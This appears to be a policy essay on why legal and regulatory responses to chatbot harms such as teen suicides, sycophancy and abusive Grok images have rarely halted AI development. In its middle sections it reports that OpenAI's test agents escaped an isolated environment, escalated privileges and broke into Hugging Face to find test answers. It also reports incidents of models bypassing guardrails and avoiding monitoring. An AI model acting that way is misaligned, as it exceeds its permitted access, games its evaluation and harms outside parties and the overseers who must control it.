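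OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The launch came two months after Florida sued and in the same month as the Meta settlement, and either could have influenced OpenAI. The company's public statements usually describe such changes as continuing work with experts. When responding to the stalking suit, OpenAI said it had kept improving ChatGPT's responses to distress with the help of mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

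The new product did not prevent the October suits. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, which found failures in ChatGPT for Teens that month, urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one.

### Whether the changes reduced harm

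The published evidence is mostly about how chatbots behave, with very little on whether their users are safer. OpenAI found far fewer poor responses in its own tests after its 2025 safeguards, but outside testers have found protections that don't work as intended.

The number of lawsuits is no better a guide to users' safety, because families sue long after the harm. Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death. If a safeguard halved the harm immediately but families took a year on average to sue, new suits could continue at the old rate for most of that year, and publicity might even increase them.

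Character.AI's age limit gives researchers an unusually good chance to measure whether a product change reduced harm. They could compare 17-year-old users, who lost open-ended conversations, with 18-year-olds, who kept them. If hospital visits for self-harm fell among the 17-year-olds and stayed level among the 18-year-olds, the limit probably helped.

Researchers would need the company's account records to make this comparison. If a tenth of 17-year-olds used the app and the limit cut those users' hospital visits by 5%, visits among all 17-year-olds would fall by only about 0.5%, which is too little to notice. Even with the records, the comparison could fail if many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. Moving would be easy, since nearly a third of US teenagers say they use chatbots daily, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites.

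The table shows what each response has restricted so far. OpenAI paused some frontier training in 2026 because of its agents' behaviour and its models' cyber abilities, not because of harm to chatbot users.

| Harm alleged | Response | What it restricted | Frontier training affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage suicides and mental health crises linked to Character.AI | Private suits, since settled, and a voluntary age limit | Open-ended conversations for under-18s | No |
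| Suicides and psychological harm linked to ChatGPT | Coordinated private suits, parental controls and age prediction | Some content and features for minors | No |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Withdrawal of one update in 2025, and of the whole model from ChatGPT in 2026 | One version, then one ageing model | No |
| Harassment by one ChatGPT user | Temporary court order | One account | No |
| Self-harm linked to companion chatbots | New York and California laws | Companion chatbots without a self-harm procedure | No |
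| Deception of the public and harm to minors by ChatGPT | Suits by Florida and eight other states | Nothing by court order so far | No |
| Similar harms alleged by Texas | Suit seeking a ban for minors and outside approval of new models | Nothing yet, but potentially minors' access and new releases in Texas | No, even if Texas wins these orders |

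## Why the response has stopped short of a halt

None of these responses to chatbot harm has interrupted the training of frontier models, but Florida has now asked a court to do so. On 28 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction that would apply while Florida's June suit against OpenAI continues. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) describes a stop that would last until additional safety measures were in place. The injunction would halt development at one company, which Florida had not specifically requested in June.

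### Which evidence supports which request

Florida also wants the court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI has no adequate way to keep them out, and it quotes researchers who tested how ChatGPT treats minors and whose reaction was "there are no guardrails" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The state repeats its June requests for orders against misleading safety claims and collecting young children's data without parental consent. It also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and wants it to stop prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

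Florida's suit began with harm to users, and in June the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. But as Stan and Walker and Lotz describe the motion, the case for stopping development of new models rests on what OpenAI's agents did to other people's computers. Florida cites the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, none of which involved a chatbot harming the person talking to it.

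Florida does cite one very large total, from a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, for example by bypassing guardrails or trying to avoid monitoring. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is therefore a count of failures of control and is weak evidence about injuries. It also can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of agent runs. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 over 30 million runs, but one in a million over 30 billion.

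Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has already publicly endorsed the restraint they are requesting and has "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Florida's order would hold back only OpenAI while its competitors kept training, which would be much worse for the company than a slowdown that applied to everyone.

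By early December there was no public report of a hearing or a ruling. A judge might well treat the requests separately, because most of Florida's claims concern how OpenAI designed, marketed and sold ChatGPT. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, an order against misleading claims would directly address that wrong. An order to stop training a model that nobody has marketed yet has much less to do with deceiving consumers, though the state's public nuisance claim may support it better.

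### Countries that did switch a chatbot off

Governments outside the United States have halted the deployment of whole chatbots over diffuse harm. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and then the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. No single image was a catastrophe, but at the peak hourly rate Grok would have produced about 160,000 a day. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after X, the social network that offers Grok, had restricted the feature or promised safeguards.

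Italy's data protection authority acted earlier. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. At the end of March it issued a similar order against ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not check users' ages and, in the authority's view, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. OpenAI cut off Italian users, then restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to training on personal data, and a step asking users to confirm their age.

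Both Italian orders were triggered by a broken rule, regardless of how many people had come to harm. European data protection law lets an authority ban unlawful processing without proof that anyone was injured. The orders stopped access only within Italy, and OpenAI could go on developing models elsewhere.

Minnesota has taken a narrower approach, with a law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. Grok's developer, xAI, has sued to block it. The court refused to suspend the law immediately and scheduled a hearing for 19 August 2026 on a longer suspension. The state argued that xAI was unlikely to win and could not show irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). If the law survives, xAI will have to block nudification in Minnesota but can leave the rest of Grok unchanged.

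### The break-in that interrupted training

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw, gained extra privileges and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, according to KQED. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

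This was a discrete event but hardly a catastrophe. No deaths were reported, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion, so it fell far short of the thresholds in California's SB 53. A KQED headline described the attack as slipping past the state's AI law. Officials still responded quickly. Fifteen states demanded answers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena.

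| Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July | Response |
|---|---|
| 13 | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI |
| 28 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning |
| 34 | Alabama announces its subpoena |
| 69 | Florida asks a court to halt the development of new models |
| 118 | California sues OpenAI |

In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had said it would resume only with additional safeguards and "alignment improvements". These short, voluntary halts by one company are the only ones in this record that reached frontier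 training.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, treats developing the company's models as a danger in itself. The state alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting on them, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

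OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and described its response to the attack as extensive and transparent. But California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, even a state with subpoena powers can't yet tell how serious the 80 incidents were.

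### Missing powers and slow courts

No authority has the power to halt AI development when cumulative harm reaches some level, which is one explanation for the lack of halts. If this were the main reason, governments would act only where the law already gave them a suitable power. Italy and the countries that blocked Grok fit this prediction, because they could use existing powers over personal data and internet access. American states have to persuade a judge first.

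A lack of legal power does not explain the June order against Anthropic very well, since the US government cut off access to two models without publishing any standard beforehand. It also can't explain the companies' own decisions. OpenAI needs nobody's permission to stop training, and it stopped twice because of its agents. When the harm was to ChatGPT's users, it added safeguards and withdrew a model but did not stop training. The European Commission will provide a better test of this explanation, because it has been able to seek the restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model since August 2026.

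Another possible reason is that courts are built to decide individual claims, so injured people can win money or protection for themselves, but nobody can bring the whole of the harm before a judge. In 2025, for example, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from operating in the state. OpenAI answered that potential future harms were not an injury he could sue over and that, even at best, stopping the company would not redress them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

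States can sue on behalf of the public, so they can be expected to ask for more than families do, and they have. But Florida's motion also counts against this explanation. Florida could have argued that suicides and addiction together justified stopping new models, yet it appears to have based that request on the agents.

Courts are slow. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, arguing that it referred to a federal law on children's privacy, while the state maintained that its case rested only on Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge found that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. By then the parties had spent more than three months establishing which court would hear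 the case, which is longer than OpenAI's entire August pause.

### Where the harm happens

Companies may also avoid halts because they can remove the harmful part of a product and keep the rest. If so, responses should be broader when the harmful part is harder to separate. Character.AI could end open-ended conversations for minors and keep its other features, and X could restrict Grok's image editing. No one can switch off an agent's readiness to break rules like a product feature, and OpenAI responded to it by pausing training.

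The countries that blocked Grok don't fit this explanation well, since they shut off the whole chatbot over one function. But only X could change Grok, and a regulator without access to a product may have to choose between blocking all of it and doing nothing. Emotional dependence is a bigger problem for the explanation. A chatbot's warm, human-like manner is present in every conversation, which is partly why Florida objects even to the word "I". If faults that are hard to separate from the product led to halts, dependence should have led to one for adults as well as for minors, and it hasn't.

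More of the record fits a simpler pattern, in which each halt stopped the activity where the problem arose. Governments blocked a deployed chatbot because people were using it to make abusive images. A halt on training would have done little for the people the chatbot was already harming. The US government restricted access to two models that Anthropic had released because it was worried about a way to bypass their safeguards. OpenAI paused parts of its training because its agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

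If this is why development halts have not followed diffuse harm, a single catastrophe might not lead to one either. Suppose someone used a released model to help kill 60 people. A government following the same pattern would withdraw the model but might let its developer keep training the next one. It would have reason to stop the training only if the attack revealed something about future models, or if the political reaction were strong enough to override the pattern. But a long series of small break-ins by agents in training could justify a development halt even if no single one did much damage. California comes close to making that argument in its suit, where it says the attack on Hugging Face would be concerning enough alone and then lists other attacks.

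### How much proof a halt has needed

Unproved causation is a large part of the remaining explanation. A sexualised image made with Grok is itself the harm, so its origin is clear without a baseline. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face through computer records. With a suicide or a fraud, even a full transcript may not show what would have happened without the AI. Halts prompted by these harms have covered only a feature, an age group or an ageing model.

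Some halts came before proof of harm. Italy acted against Replika because of a risk, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors without any finding that it had caused a death. Both measures did the public fairly little harm, because few Italians depended on Replika and adults could still use Character.AI. Similarly, the CDC accepted weak evidence against RotaShield because postponing vaccination over the summer would do little harm. Officials and companies therefore seem to want more proof when a halt would do more harm. They could want very strong proof before halting a chatbot with more than a billion users, and the available data on suicide fall far short of that.

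Causation can't fully explain OpenAI's pauses, either. Nobody disputed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was acting on a prediction that the next model would behave the same way. It could have reasoned similarly about chatbot harm after failing to foresee GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it chose to withdraw the update and improve its tests.

### Scattered victims

Political scientists offer explanations unrelated to evidence. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share, because each member gains from success whether or not they helped. Suppose a stricter law would save a million fraud victims $100 each and cost AI companies $100 million in total. A victim who spent a week lobbying would gain at most $100 and hardly change the outcome, but a company facing a large part of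 the cost would have good reason to hire lobbyists.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, extended this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who pays for a rule and who benefits. Halting a chatbot would cost one company heavily and benefit people who don't know they would otherwise have been harmed. Wilson called this pattern "entrepreneurial politics" because such rules usually need a skilled advocate who can mobilise the public. A halt is harder to achieve than most such rules because the chatbot's many users would also lose something and might side with the company.

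This predicts that fraud should attract less action against AI developers than suicide does, even though recorded losses from fraud are enormous, and so far it has. A bereaved family suffers a loss large enough to make years of litigation worthwhile, has a particular company to blame, and can tell a story that legislators remember. Victims of AI-aided fraud often don't know that AI was involved, let alone whose model was used. Elected attorneys general, who resemble Wilson's entrepreneurs, have also chosen cases involving children and a well-known defendant.

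The prediction that concentrated costs lead companies to resist effectively fits the evidence less well. OpenAI paused its own training while, as Insurance Journal notes, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Perhaps it expected to lose more from a second attack than from two weeks of delay. California is also a difficult case. Many leading AI companies are based there, so the state has much more to lose from a halt than Indonesia does, yet it still sued. But it waited longer than Florida to go to court over the attack and, in Boone's account, seeks changes to OpenAI's practices rather than an end to its training.

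### Sudden events

Political scientists call events that prompt officials to act "focusing events." Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition closely, but deaths among chatbot users don't, because they happen separately and often become public only when a family sues.

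Psychologists have found that numbers alone move people little. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic invited people who had just earned $5 to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. An official who sees only a rising total of complaints may likewise feel less urgency than one who has heard about a single case.

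Both ideas suggest that a sudden event should get a faster response than greater harm that builds up slowly. The 13 days between OpenAI's disclosure and the letter from 15 states are consistent with that. Grok is a partial exception, because governments blocked it within weeks even though the harm was scattered over many victims. But the images had appeared in a sudden surge on a public network where anyone could see them. A sudden start may matter more for drawing attention than whether the harm is in one place.

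A diffuse harm can also produce its own focusing event when one victim becomes widely known. Adam Raine's parents gave the public a name and a detailed story, and OpenAI announced parental controls on the day they sued. But attention does not explain the kind of response, since attention to Hugging Face led to a pause in training instead. The difference is what one would expect if companies and officials stop the activity in which the harm arose.

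A single prominent incident can also bring many others to light. After the Hugging Face attack drew officials' interest, they began asking how many similar incidents there had been, and California now relies on more than 80. Those incidents might otherwise have stayed unknown. Regulators should not have to wait for a famous case before they start collecting the same information about chatbot harm.

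### Whether suits and product changes are the right response

It is quite possible that nothing went wrong when the response stopped short of a halt, although all these explanations are based on the assumption that a halt was needed and something prevented it. If one feature of a chatbot harms some users, the company can fix that feature while everyone else keeps the benefits of the product. A court can hear both sides, order the company to produce documents, and compare the product with a safer design. If regulators halted a product because of the current suicide figures, they would not know whether it had caused more deaths than it prevented.

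Liability can also make companies safer without a halt. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent 20 deaths. If each death is valued at $8 million, the harm avoided is worth $160 million. A company that had to pay for every death it caused would adopt the safeguard to save money. Legislators would not have to predict which safeguards work best, since the company usually knows its product better than they do.

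The argument depends on companies paying for the harm. If only one family in ten sued and won, the company would expect the safeguard to save it $16 million in damages, so spending $50 million on it would no longer make sense. Courts could correct for this by awarding ten times the loss in successful cases. But that fails when a product slightly raises the risk of a common harm, because families with only statistical evidence would normally all lose, leaving no awards to multiply.

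State penalties don't have this weakness, because a company can owe them for each deceptive statement or unlawful use of a child's data, even if no one proves an injury. But because these penalties depend on the number of violations, the maker of an honestly advertised product that killed hundreds might owe very little.

Lawsuits and product changes are therefore the better response when investigators can identify a fault and the company can fix it, as in most of the cases so far. They are weak against small increases in common harms, and against harm that continues for years while a case moves between courts. Temporary injunctions are meant to limit harm during that delay. Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT is a plausible use of an injunction, although it would also cut off many teenagers who are not being harmed. A judge could grant that request while refusing to stop OpenAI from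 developing new models.
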